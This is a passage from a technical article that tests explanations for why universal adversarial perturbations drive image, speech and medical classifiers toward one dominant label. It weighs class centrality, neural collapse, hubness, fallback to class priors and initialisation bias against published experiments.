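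The classes differ much less in the reverse test than in dominance. Imitating "left" fools only about 1.3 times as many clips as imitating "up", yet in an ordinary attack "left" often accounts for around 90% of the fooled clips and "up" for a few per cent. The attack probably magnifies a small advantage as it builds its perturbation. Once the early steps have raised the logit for "left", the boundary with "left" is closer for the remaining clips, and DeepFool is more likely to cross it again.

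*FG-UAP* also provides some evidence from images. It reports attacks on VGG16 that targeted brain coral and ten other classes, one at a time. The attack sent 93.73% of images to brain coral when that was the target, and between 72.67% and 83.67% to each of the other targets. An older attack achieved 91.40% for brain coral and at most 82.25% for the rest. Brain coral is therefore an unusually easy target, as the hypothesis predicts, but comparing it with ten of the 999 other classes can't show that it is the easiest. Even if a quarter of all classes were easier targets, a random choice of ten would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

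The hypothesis does not explain why a network is more sensitive to one class than another. Recognition accuracy does not seem to be the reason. The speech network recognises "silence", "yes", "stop" and "up" best, with accuracies from 92% to almost 100%. In the reverse test, "silence" and "yes" were the two weakest targets, while "up" and "stop" came third and fourth.

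## The view that the favoured label is the class nearest the average

A network may be easier to push towards one class than another because of where the classes lie. If one class is in the middle of the others, inputs on every side are fairly close to it, and an untargeted attack might often end there. The favoured label would then be the class whose mean is nearest the average of all the class means.

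This argument works for the average size of the perturbation needed to reach a class. It works less well for universal perturbations, which move every input the same way and so tend to carry inputs past the middle.

### Why a central class is cheap to reach

This view is most plausible for a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class mean. Real networks come close to this. Papyan and colleagues found that the labels networks gave to test images increasingly matched those of the nearest class means in the last-layer features as training went on.

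In such a classifier, the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their means. An input at the mean of class i must therefore travel at least half the distance to the mean of class j before it gets the label j. Let m₁ to m_K be the means of K classes, and let m be the average of those means. The average squared distance from all the class means to m_j is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|m_i-m_j\|^2=\|m_j-m\|^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|m_i-m\|^2$$

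This follows from writing m_i − m_j as (m_i − m) + (m − m_j) and expanding the square. The cross terms cancel because differences from an average sum to zero. The squared m_i − m term, averaged over i, is the same for every class j, so the average varies only with the distance from m_j to m and is lowest for the central class. In the toy training set, the averages are 4.33 for dog, the central class, 4.67 for ship and 5.67 for cat.

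The formula uses squared distances, which give extra weight to distant classes. With ordinary distances, the class nearest the average may not have the smallest total distance to the others. For example, if five class means lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, their average is 4, and the class at 3 is nearest to it. The distances from the other classes to the class at 3 add up to 17, but the distances to the class at 2 add up to 16.

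A more serious problem is that the class that takes the smallest perturbation to reach on average may not be the nearest rival of any other class. If five class means lie at −11, −10, 0, 10 and 11, the class at 0 is clearly the closest to the others on average, but the classes at −11 and −10 are only 1 apart, as are those at 10 and 11. DeepFool crosses the nearest boundary, so it would move an input from any of the four outer classes to the class 1 away, never to the class at 0. This arrangement is plausible because ImageNet has many groups of similar classes, such as breeds of dog.

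### What one shared push does

A universal perturbation doesn't let each input take its own shortest route. As a simple model, suppose that it adds the same vector v to the features of every input. An input at m_i then moves to m_i + v, and the nearest mean is the one with the highest value of

$$m_k\cdot v+m_k\cdot m_i-\tfrac{1}{2}\|m_k\|^2$$

This follows from expanding the squared distance between m_i + v and m_k and dropping the terms that are the same for every k. Only the m_k·v term grows as v gets longer, so a long enough push gives every input the label of the class with the largest m_k·v, which is the class whose mean lies farthest in the direction of the push.

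The class with the largest m_k·v cannot be one whose mean lies inside the convex hull of the other means, which is the shape that a tight wrapping around them would enclose. Any point inside the hull is a weighted average of those means, so m_k·v would be a weighted average of their values and could not be larger than all of them.

The effect of a push can change with its length, as in an example with three classes whose means are at −2, 0 and 2 and whose boundaries are at −1 and 1.

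| Position of the input | No shift | Shift of 1.5 | Shift of 3.5 | Shift of −3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | first | middle | last | first |
| 0 | middle | last | last | first |
| 2 | last | last | last | first |

A shift of 1.5 sends the first class to the middle one, as the central-class idea predicts, but it also sends the middle class to the last. A shift of 3.5 sends everything to the last class. No single shift moves inputs from both sides into the middle class, because a shift that brings one side closer to the middle takes the other side farther away.

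A central class can still dominate when the other classes are spread unevenly around it. For example, nine classes might lie at −1 along some direction, with small differences in other directions that cancel out on average, while a tenth lies at 0 and an eleventh at 9. The average along this direction is 0, so the tenth class is central, and a shift of +1 moves all nine classes into it. Once the shift exceeds 5.5, all the classes are labelled as the eleventh.

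Which case applies to a real attack depends on how far it moves the features compared with the gaps between class means. *FG-UAP* found that perturbed photos' features gather around a new direction, which suggests a long shift, but it did not measure which classes were central. The simple model also leaves out that, in a real network, the same pixel change moves the features of different images somewhat differently.

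### No class is central after full neural collapse

Networks trained long enough on balanced data approach neural collapse, in which all the class means are equally far from their average and none is central. In the ideal form, the angle between any two of them, measured from that average, is also the same and as wide as possible. With K classes, the cosine of this angle is

$$\cos\theta=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

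Three class means form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120 degrees at its centre. Four form a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes, the angle at the centre between any two means is barely more than 90 degrees.

In this arrangement ‖m_j − m‖ is the same for every class, so by the first formula every class is equally easy to reach on average. No mean lies inside the convex hull of the others, so a long push in the right direction can make the network choose any class. Papyan and colleagues note that no pair of classes is then easier to confuse than any other. The layout of the classes favours none of them, so a dominant label in a fully collapsed network would have to come from the way the network turns pixel changes into feature changes.

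Networks trained on ImageNet, which is nearly balanced, have strongly dominant labels. This would rule out centrality as the cause if those networks had fully collapsed, because every class would then be equally far from the average, but there is no evidence that they had. Papyan and colleagues trained their own ImageNet networks for 300 passes over 600 images per class, whereas the attack studies mostly used ready-made ones. *FG-UAP* found that features in six of the ready-made networks clustered about as tightly within each class as in the 2020 experiments, but tight clusters can still lie at unequal distances from the average.

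Some networks have too few features to reach the ideal form. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), a study of the same phenomenon in language models, lists the conditions for it, which include training past zero error and having no more classes than the number of features plus one. The three DeiT transformers have 192, 384 and 768 last-layer features for 1,000 classes, so their class means cannot all be equally far from one another. Even so, their top labels' shares were within the range for the convolutional networks, most of which have enough features.

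Papyan and colleagues ran DeepFool on 100 test images for each network at successive stages of training, and found that fooling the network took larger perturbations as collapse progressed. They recorded the size of each perturbation but not the label it led to. Repeating the experiment and recording the labels would show whether attacks favour central classes early in training and spread more evenly across classes as the distances from the average become equal.

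### Unequal classes and earlier layers

When some classes have many more training examples than others, the symmetry breaks, and a class can be central again. Theoretical accounts differ on which class that would be.

*Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) analyses networks without the usual non-linear steps. In its solution, the features of different classes are at right angles to each other, and larger classes have shorter feature vectors and longer weight vectors in the final layer. From this we can work out which class is central. If the class means are at right angles and h_j is the mean of class j, then

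$$\|h_j-m\|^2=\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right)\|h_j\|^2+\|m\|^2$$

With more than two classes, the shortest mean is therefore the nearest to the average. For example, if three classes have means of length 1, 2 and 2, their squared distances from the average are 1.33, 2.33 and 2.33. In this model, the majority class is the central class. Its weight vector is also longer, so a feature change of a given size along that vector changes its logit more. If attacks on such a network favoured the majority class, centrality and label frequency would explain the result equally well.

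Other work suggests the opposite. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) finds that when some classes are large and the rest are small, the weight vectors of all the small classes merge once the imbalance passes a certain level. The network then gives the small classes equal probabilities for any input. In the related model of *Imbalance Trouble* (2022), the vectors of the small classes get steadily closer as the imbalance grows, but merge only in the limit of infinite imbalance. Zhang, Li and colleagues found in *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification* (2024) that imbalance brings both the class means and the weight vectors of small classes closer together.

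Suppose a dataset has two large classes and eight small ones, and the means of the small classes are nearly identical. The average of all ten class means then lies near the small classes, so the central class is a rare one. Attacking a network trained on this dataset could separate the two explanations, because a preference for a large class would count against centrality and a preference for a small one would count against frequency. Researchers would have to measure the class means first, since the deep linear model predicts a different layout.

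Changing how training averages the loss can restore the symmetry. The usual method averages over all examples, so large classes count for more. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, average within each class first and then across classes. They prove that the lowest possible value of this loss gives the ideal arrangement, even on imbalanced data. The proof sets every feature vector to length 1 and requires at least K − 1 features. Retraining a network this way could remove a central class, but it wouldn't show that centrality had caused a dominant label, because weighting the classes equally also removes the effect of class frequency.

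A central class is more plausible in earlier layers, even on balanced data. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found partial collapse in most layers of the networks they examined, usually more in deeper layers. The angles between class means widened steadily with depth, while the features of each class drew together mostly in the early layers. A class could therefore be central in the middle of a network but not at the end. Because a perturbation passes through all these layers, that earlier position might still affect where it ends up, though the last layer assigns the label.

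### The mean image as a perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran a test that seems to bear directly on averages. They used the mean ImageNet image as a perturbation for CaffeNet and compared it with random noise, perturbations computed for one randomly chosen image, the sum of many single-image perturbations, and their universal perturbation. They rescaled each to a range of lengths. At similar lengths, the universal perturbation fooled far more images than any of the others.

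The result shows that adding the average picture to other pictures is not an especially effective way to fool the network, so a universal attack doesn't succeed just by adding a faint average photo. But the researchers reported only fooling rates for this comparison, so we don't know which labels the fooled images received or whether one dominated.

Adding the mean image also doesn't move a photo towards the mean. If x is a photo and x̄ is the mean image, a step towards the mean is t(x̄ − x) for some fraction t. This step subtracts part of the photo, so it differs from photo to photo. Adding t·x̄ subtracts nothing and shifts every photo by the same amount in the same direction.

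In the toy set, even a long push in the direction of the average of the class means, v = (1.67, 0.67), doesn't favour dog, the central class. A nearest-mean classifier labels every input ship after such a push, because m_k·v, where m_k is the mean of class k, is 5.0 for ship, 4.67 for dog and 0 for cat.

A better test of this view would be to fade each photo gradually into the mean image and record the network's label at each step. Every photo would end with the mean image's label, so the test would be whether the network assigned that label early, while the photo's own content was still clear. This would test the average in pixels, so the result could differ from that of a test based on last-layer features.

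### Hubs near the middle of the data

Research on search and recommendation offers the best evidence that a central position can attract many inputs. In data with many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of a surprisingly large number of others.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, drew 10,000 random points and counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another point. In three dimensions the counts were fairly even, with a skewness of 0.12, where 0 means a symmetric spread. In 100 dimensions the skewness was 5.4, because a few points had very high counts. These points, called hubs, tend to lie near the mean of the data. This is because the formula for class means also holds for individual points, so a point slightly nearer the mean is on average slightly nearer to all the others. In many dimensions all distances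 become similar, so a small difference can decide which neighbour is nearest.

This pattern is weaker when the data form separate clusters, as the classes in a classifier do. Hubs then tend to lie near the centres of clusters instead of near the overall mean. One of the 50 real datasets in *Hubs in Space* describes 2,000 handwritten digits by 216 numbers each. A digit's neighbour count had a correlation of −0.11 with its distance from the overall mean and −0.69 with its distance from the nearest cluster mean.

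Hubs also occur in the features of image networks. *GICDM* (2026) found them in VGG16, Inception and two DINO models, on datasets that included ImageNet. But these hubs are individual images, and their existence doesn't imply that one class mean is close to all the others.

CLIP offers a closer parallel, because it represents class names and pictures as points in the same space. In *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP*, Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) proved that the point with the highest average cosine similarity to a set of pictures is the average of their representations, after each is scaled to length 1. They then searched for a text close to that point. For one CLIP model, they found a string of mostly meaningless words, including "color photo", that scored 0.842 on average as a caption for a standard set of pictures, compared with 0.759 for captions written by people. Adding this string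 to the list of possible captions reduced the share of pictures for which the model ranked a correct caption first from 50.5% to 44.2%.

An image can become a hub in the same way. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, changed each pixel of a picture by at most 16 out of 255 to bring its representation close to the average representation of 100 captions. The picture became the top search result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 other captions, while the strongest natural hub in the collection was the top result for 102.

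These two experiments show that an item in the middle can be the nearest match for most inputs. In both, however, the researchers added a new item in the middle, whereas a universal attack instead moves the inputs and leaves the classes in place. Training also tends to push class means away from the middle, so a classifier may have no class in the position these hubs occupied.

### When a shared shift creates hubs in CLIP

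Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied a case in which the inputs do move together. CLIP places pictures and texts in two separate clusters, and a common correction brings the clusters closer by moving every picture by one fixed vector and every text by the opposite vector. If g is the average picture minus the average text, t_c is the text for class c, and α is the strength of the correction, the change in a picture's scores that differs between classes is

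$$-\alpha\,(g\cdot t_c)$$

This is the m_k·v rule, with −αg as the shared push and t_c in place of the class mean. Moving the texts adds the same amount to every class's score for a given picture, so it doesn't affect the ranking. CLIP also rescales every representation to length 1 before comparing them, which the formula leaves out.

The rule predicted the favoured labels well. At α = 0.5, Sato and colleagues ranked the classes in each of ten image collections by this term and by how many predictions each class gained. The rank correlation was positive in every collection and averaged 0.80. Subtracting the predicted bias from the scores made the labels less concentrated in every collection, which shows that the bias had helped to cause the concentration. At the most damaging strength, an average of 29% of the pictures that the correction caused CLIP to misclassify in each collection went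 to the most common wrong label.

Sato and colleagues produced the shift by correcting CLIP's internal representations, not by attacking pixels. The correction also moved the pictures towards the average text, so a class whose text lay near that average may have gained because the pictures were pushed towards it, rather than because it was central. A shift in an unrelated direction would separate these two explanations.

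Hubs can also have causes other than position. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that the hubs in language models' predictions are frequent tokens, which are common words or pieces of words.

### How to test centrality against dominant labels

No published study seems to have measured whether dominant labels belong to central classes, though the data would be easy to collect. Researchers could take a trained network, compute the mean last-layer features of each class, and rank the classes by distance from the average of those means. They could then run many untargeted universal attacks and check whether the dominant labels are among the classes closest to that average.

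Centrality alone is unlikely to explain the results so far. A trained network has one fixed central class in a given feature space, but different attacks on VGG16 have produced "brain coral" and "sock", and ten runs on the speech network produced three different leading labels. Centrality could still make some labels more likely than others, and this would show up in the ranking over many attacks.

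Testing a perturbation at increasing sizes, starting from zero, would be more informative than testing one size. If the shift model is right, a central class should be most favoured at small sizes, where inputs have only begun to cross boundaries, and then lose inputs to a class farther out. Reversing the perturbation would add a second check, since large perturbations in opposite directions should favour classes on opposite sides. Attacks computed separately for each input are the most likely to favour a central class, because each input can approach the middle from its own side, although it may reach another nearby class first.

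## The view that fooled networks fall back on the most common class

A network's default answer may depend on how often each label occurred in training rather than on where the classes lie. When an input carries little usable information, the output may move towards the best constant prediction, the one that would do best if the network ignored its input. If some classes are more common than others, that prediction usually ranks the most common class first. If a universal perturbation made photos unreadable to the network, the dominant label could be this default.

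There is good evidence that networks drift this way on blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar inputs. Attacked inputs seem to behave differently.

### Deriving the best constant prediction

Suppose that a network gives every input the same class probabilities, p₁ to p_K, and that class k makes up a share q_k of the training examples. Cross-entropy charges −log p_k for each example of class k, so the average loss is

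$$-\sum_k q_k\log p_k=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k+\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the network's output. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when every p_k equals q_k. The best constant prediction is therefore the list of class frequencies.

For squared error, let y_i be the target for example i and ȳ the average target. The loss of a constant output f is then

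$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|f-y_i\|^2=\|f-\bar y\|^2+\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|y_i-\bar y\|^2$$

Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f = ȳ. For a network that predicts people's ages, the best constant prediction is the average age. If the targets are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the best constant prediction is again the list of class frequencies.

With two classes split 90/10, the best constant prediction under cross-entropy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the label is the majority class. With 1,000 equally common classes, each gets 0.1% and they all tie. A real network would only approximate this tie, so one class could be slightly ahead and become the label of every unreadable input. A network that falls back on this prediction could therefore favour one label even when trained on balanced data, but with confidence close to 0.1%. Confidence is thus a better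 test of this view than the label alone.

### Why unfamiliar inputs lead to a default

Kang and colleagues tested for this drift on eight datasets, which included photos of objects, faces and skin lesions as well as Amazon reviews. They gave the trained networks inputs of a different kind, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches of ImageNet objects, blurred faces and reviews by other customers. They measured how unfamiliar these inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from the original data. The more easily the classifier could do so, the closer the networks' outputs generally came to the best constant prediction. The pattern held for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three loss functions.

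One of these losses, which trains a network to predict a standard deviation along with each estimate, helps rule out the idea that outputs merely shrink towards zero. The predicted standard deviations grew for unfamiliar inputs, as expected if the output is approaching the best constant prediction.

Kang and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a network's layers process features. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by weights and adds numbers, called biases, that are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. Familiar inputs have features that lie largely along these directions, while the features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them and shrink from layer to layer, so the biases make up more and more of the output. When the researchers calculated what a late layer would produce from features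 of zero, the result was close to the best constant prediction.

A hypothetical network trained on a 90/10 split might end with biases of 2.2 for the common class and 0 for the rare one. A clear example of the rare class adds 6 to that class's logit, so the network chooses it with 98% confidence. If the features shrink to a tenth of their size, they add only 0.6, and the network chooses the common class with 83% confidence. With no features, its confidence in the common class is 90%.

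*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes when networks fall back on an average or dominant answer and when they do not. A classifier's probabilities are bounded, normalisation layers limit the size of its features, and very unfamiliar high-dimensional inputs may leave its output determined by little more than the biases. A network without normalisation that predicts an unbounded quantity from a few numbers tends instead to extrapolate in a straight line. Rocha and colleagues trained one to compute x² for x between −3 and 3, where the average target is 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 rather than a value near that average. Fallback is possible in image classifiers, but this does not show whether an attack triggers it.

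### Attacked inputs move away from the default

One of the two exceptions Kang and colleagues report is an adversarial attack. They altered MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. By their measure, the altered digits were more unfamiliar than normal ones, but the network's outputs were farther from the best constant prediction. The features were also larger in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the features more closely with the weights, whereas blur and most noise do the opposite.

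The other exception is a network that estimates age from photos of faces. Speckled noise moved its estimates away from the average and towards higher ages, possibly because the network treats uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Universal perturbations may work similarly, by adding a texture that the network treats as evidence for a class.

The MNIST attack computed a separate perturbation for each digit, so it is only indirect evidence about universal attacks. Showing a network a universal perturbation by itself is a more direct test, because the input is unfamiliar and contains no photo. ImageNet's classes are nearly balanced, so a network that fell back on class frequencies would have a confidence of about 0.1% in its label. The four networks that Ye and colleagues tested labelled the perturbations with 94% to 100% confidence.

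Noise was one of the shifts that caused fallback in experiments by Kang and colleagues, so if "brain coral" were VGG16's default label, the network should often give that label to noisy photos. It almost never did in the test by Zhang and colleagues.

### Medical classifiers often favour rare diagnoses

Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, attacked networks trained on classes of very unequal size, where the majority-class view clearly implies which label should dominate. One task was to sort photos of skin lesions into seven diagnoses. The table compares the number of training images for each diagnosis with the dominant labels that untargeted universal attacks produced on the Inception V3 network.

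| Diagnosis | Training images | Share | Dominant under the L2 limit | Dominant under the L-infinity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 4,689 | 67.0% | No | No |
| Melanoma | 778 | 11.1% | No | No |
| Benign keratosis | 764 | 10.9% | No | Yes |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 370 | 5.3% | No | Yes |
| Actinic keratosis | 229 | 3.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Vascular lesion | 94 | 1.3% | No | No |
| Dermatofibroma | 76 | 1.1% | Yes | Yes |

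Two-thirds of the training images show moles, but "mole" was not dominant in either attack. Hirano and colleagues attribute this to the attack's goal of changing as many labels as possible. If every photo were labelled "mole", the two-thirds that were moles already would count as failures, so the attack could fool the network on at most a third. If every photo were labelled "dermatofibroma", the attack could fool it on about 99%. A targeted attack with half the size limit did push the network towards "mole", giving 93.3% of test photos that label.

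These results count against the idea that fooled networks favour the most common diagnosis, but less clearly against the idea that they fall back on a default prediction. During training, the researchers repeated images of the rarer diagnoses to compensate for the imbalance. If this made all seven diagnoses equally frequent, the best prediction that ignores the image would give each a probability of one-seventh, so a network that fell back on it would not favour moles.

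The same difficulty arises in a more extreme case. Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020), in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, attacked two networks that label chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. Only 152 of the 13,569 training images showed COVID-19, but it was the dominant label under attack. The stronger perturbations made the networks mislabel 87.4% and 85.7% of the test images, close to the 86.6% that would be wrong if every image were labelled COVID-19.

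Training here also compensated for the imbalance by giving COVID-19 images extra weight in the loss. With weights w_k, the best constant prediction gives class k a probability proportional to w_k·q_k instead of q_k. COVID-19 would be the most probable class in that prediction only if each of its images had more than about 52 times the weight of a normal image.

COVID-19 may have been a kind of default label for these networks, judging by their response to random perturbations. When the perturbations doubled in size from 1% to 2% of an average image's norm, the share of test images labelled COVID-19 rose from 12% to 25% on the smaller network and from 17% to 33% on the larger one. Hirano and colleagues suggest that the weighting made the COVID-19 decision more sensitive to pixel changes. The noise may also have resembled signs of disease.

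A dominant label can appear even when every class has the same number of training images. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto used 1,960 training eye scans for each of four diagnoses, and a universal attack still made Inception V3 give most scans the same diagnosis.

In a later study, the label that networks usually gave unfamiliar images differed from the dominant label. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used everyday photos to build perturbations for medical networks. The chest X-ray networks labelled about 80% of these photos "pneumonia", although they had trained on equal numbers of normal and pneumonia images. But the resulting perturbations made the networks label most X-rays "normal". Minagi and colleagues explain that an attack succeeds on the most sample images by changing the label that most of them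 have. The mix of images used to build a perturbation can therefore affect the dominant label more than the mix used to train the network.

### Rare classes are easier to fool

Results from attacks on single inputs fit the majority-class idea better. Much of the evidence comes from long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and the rest have few. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* that accuracy under attack fell steadily from the common classes to the rare ones.

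Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, derive this effect in a model with two classes. The common class has r times as many examples as the rare one. Each input has n features, which vary with a standard deviation of 1 around η for the common class and −η for the rare one. The classifier with the fewest errors places its boundary nearer the rare class. If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, the share of rare inputs that end up with the wrong label is

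$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability, as before. For the common class, the last term has a minus sign. With n = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and a 90/10 split, the attacker can cause errors on 53% of rare inputs but only 7% of common ones.

A universal attack on the same classifier can have the opposite bias. The classifier depends only on the sum of the features, so the strongest universal perturbations either add 0.5 to both features or subtract 0.5 from both. The table gives the calculated share of labels that each one changes for two mixes of inputs.

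| Inputs the attacker uses | Labels changed by a push towards the common class | Labels changed by a push towards the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| 90% common, 10% rare | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| 50% common, 50% rare | 13.9% | 11.4% |

When 90% of inputs come from the common class and 10% from the rare one, a push towards the rare class changes more labels because most inputs start with the common label. When the two classes have equal numbers of inputs, a push towards the common class changes more labels because the boundary is nearer the rare class. An attack on medical images could therefore favour rare diagnoses even if the network itself favours common ones.

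Researchers could separate the two effects by training a network on unequal classes, without repeating or reweighting any examples, and then building universal perturbations from equal numbers of images per class. If the majority class became the dominant label, the likely cause would be the network's bias toward that class. Low confidence in the label would suggest that the network was falling back on it, while high confidence would suggest that the boundary into that class was easier to cross.

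Class counts explain only part of the pattern in real networks. In one correction, Wu and colleagues lowered each class's logit by a multiple of the logarithm of its training count. This raised accuracy on normal images from 62.33% to 74.25%, but accuracy under a strong attack only from 28.15% to 30.45%. They still conclude that removing the preference for common classes is crucial to protecting rare ones. *TAET* (2025) reports that a defence designed for long-tailed data did poorly on the three rarest of ten classes, but also on one of the more common ones. With more than two classes, accuracy alone doesn't show whether fooled inputs from rare classes end up in common ones.

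### Favourite classes before training

A network can favour one class before it has seen any labels. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, gave photos of cats and dogs to untrained networks with random weights. Some used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Most of these assigned nearly all the photos to one animal, and the random weights determined which. Networks with a smoother function in place of ReLU and average pooling usually split the photos about evenly.

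The bias arises because ReLU outputs are never negative, so their average is positive. Each class's score is a random weighted sum of these outputs, which gives every class its own fixed offset. If these offsets differ by more than the scores vary from photo to photo, the network predicts the same class almost every time. Francazi and colleagues show that greater depth strengthens an existing bias, and *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) finds that its strength also depends on where the normalisation layers are placed.

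This kind of default fits dominant labels better than class frequencies do, because it can occur on balanced data and can produce confident predictions. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) describes large untrained networks that assign high probability to a few classes and almost none to the rest.

But training has to remove most of the bias, at least on ordinary inputs. Francazi and colleagues show that if a network gives one label to a share G of a balanced dataset with K classes, its accuracy is at most 1 − (G − 1/K). The speech network of Vadillo and colleagues labels 85.5% of clips correctly across twelve classes of nearly equal size, so it can't give any one label to more than about 23% of them. The limit does not apply to perturbed clips, where traces of the early bias might survive.

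The ImageNet results make it less likely that random starting weights determine the dominant label. If they did, separately trained networks should rarely agree on one of a thousand classes, yet "brain coral" was the top label for three of the nine networks in *FG-UAP*. A direct test would train the same network from many random starts and compare the label each one predicts most often before training with its dominant label afterwards.

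### "Unknown" and "left"

The speech label "unknown" is a plausible default for a reason other than frequency: it is the correct answer for a word that the network can't identify. It covers all spoken words outside the ten commands, so its examples have little in common. If perturbations just garbled the speech, we would expect the network to answer "unknown". That was the dominant label in three of the ten unrestricted runs, and in nine of ten when Vadillo and colleagues prevented the attack from pushing inputs towards "left".

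However, the network did not reliably fall back on "unknown" for ordinary speech. It labelled only 66.4% of the real "unknown" clips correctly, the lowest figure for any class. It labelled all of the random noise "silence" rather than "unknown".

"Left" is a counterexample to both kinds of default. It is an ordinary command word with 412 test clips, 8.4% of the total, which is almost exactly the one-twelfth that an even split would give. The network recognises it fairly well, with 89.8% accuracy. But "left" led twice as many of the unrestricted runs as "unknown". It might still be the central class in the network's features, but Vadillo and colleagues did not measure this.

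## Whether the label depends on the input being attacked

A single-input attack can push each input in its own direction, so the inputs don't have to get the same wrong label. If most of them still did, that label would look like a default of the network rather than a side effect of applying one perturbation to every input. If each input instead crosses its nearest boundary, the wrong label should vary with the true class.

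The share of inputs from true class c that receive the wrong label b, or P(b | c), is more useful here than an overall count of wrong labels, which can't separate these two cases. If b were an average label, this share would be high whatever c is. If the wrong label depends on nearby boundaries, the network might assign b to most inputs from one class and almost none from another.

### ImageNet photos usually move to a runner-up

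*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined which wrong labels single-input attacks produce. The study used 19,025 validation photos that seven networks all classified correctly. Five of the networks were convolutional, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and two were vision transformers. One attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and here kept every pixel within 38 of its original value on a scale of 0 to 255. The other, the Carlini-Wagner attack, tries to fool the network while keeping the L2 norm of the change small.

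Both attacks altered photos so that one network would give them a chosen label. Ozbulak and colleagues then gave the altered photos to other networks and studied the cases in which the second network gave a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. In 71.1% of the 289,244 adversarial examples they collected, the new label was one that the second network had ranked second to fifth for the clean photo. Four labels picked at random from the 999 wrong ones would account for 0.4%. The second- and third-ranked labels alone accounted for 59.6%, and the two attacks gave nearly the same results.

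The wrong label also tended to fall in the same broad category as the photo. The table compares the share of photos for which this happened with the share expected if wrong labels were spread evenly.

| Category of the original photo | Labels in category | Stayed in category | Even spread | Moved to a label ranked second to fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
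| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Spiders and their relatives | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Mechanisms are an exception. Attacked photos of them were almost never relabelled as other mechanisms, yet nearly two-thirds still moved to a runner-up label. ImageNet groups its classes by meaning, so two mechanisms can look nothing alike. The new label seems to depend on how similarly the network represents two classes.

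These figures rule out a single label as dominant as those in many universal attacks. About 90% of the examples made from living things were still labelled as living things, and about 89% of those made from artefacts were still labelled as artefacts. Since no label covers both, one label could have had at most 58% of all the examples, and its real share must have been far lower. In *FG-UAP*, by contrast, one universal perturbation made VGG-16 give 93% of all photos the same label. In the study by Ozbulak and colleagues, 85.5% of the examples made from canines were still labelled as canines when VGG-16 was the second network.

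That contrast was not controlled. The attacker had targeted a class on one network, which could have influenced the label the second network gave. The attacks also stopped once a photo became adversarial, which favours nearby classes because the photo never moves far past the first boundary it crosses.

### Why untargeted attacks lean towards similar classes

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, argue that untargeted attacks have targets after all. Many such attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. For an input of class c, the direction in last-layer features that raises this loss fastest is

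$$\sum_{j\neq c} p_j\,(w_j-w_c)$$

Here p_j is the probability that the network gives class j, and w_j is the weight vector from which it computes that class's logit. Each term pushes the features towards one wrong class and away from the right one, and its weight is the probability the network already gives that wrong class. (Hou and colleagues omit the w_c part by assuming a network that is always right, but the weights p_j are the same.)

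Suppose a network gives a photo of a dog probabilities of 90% for dog, 8% for cat, 1.5% for horse and 0.5% for ship. Cat then has 80% of the total weight among the wrong classes. A step towards cat raises its probability, which increases its weight at the next step. The attack therefore behaves much like one targeted at cat, even though the attacker didn't choose that label.

The runner-up doesn't have to win, as DeepFool's step in the toy classifier showed, but the ImageNet figures show that it usually does in practice.

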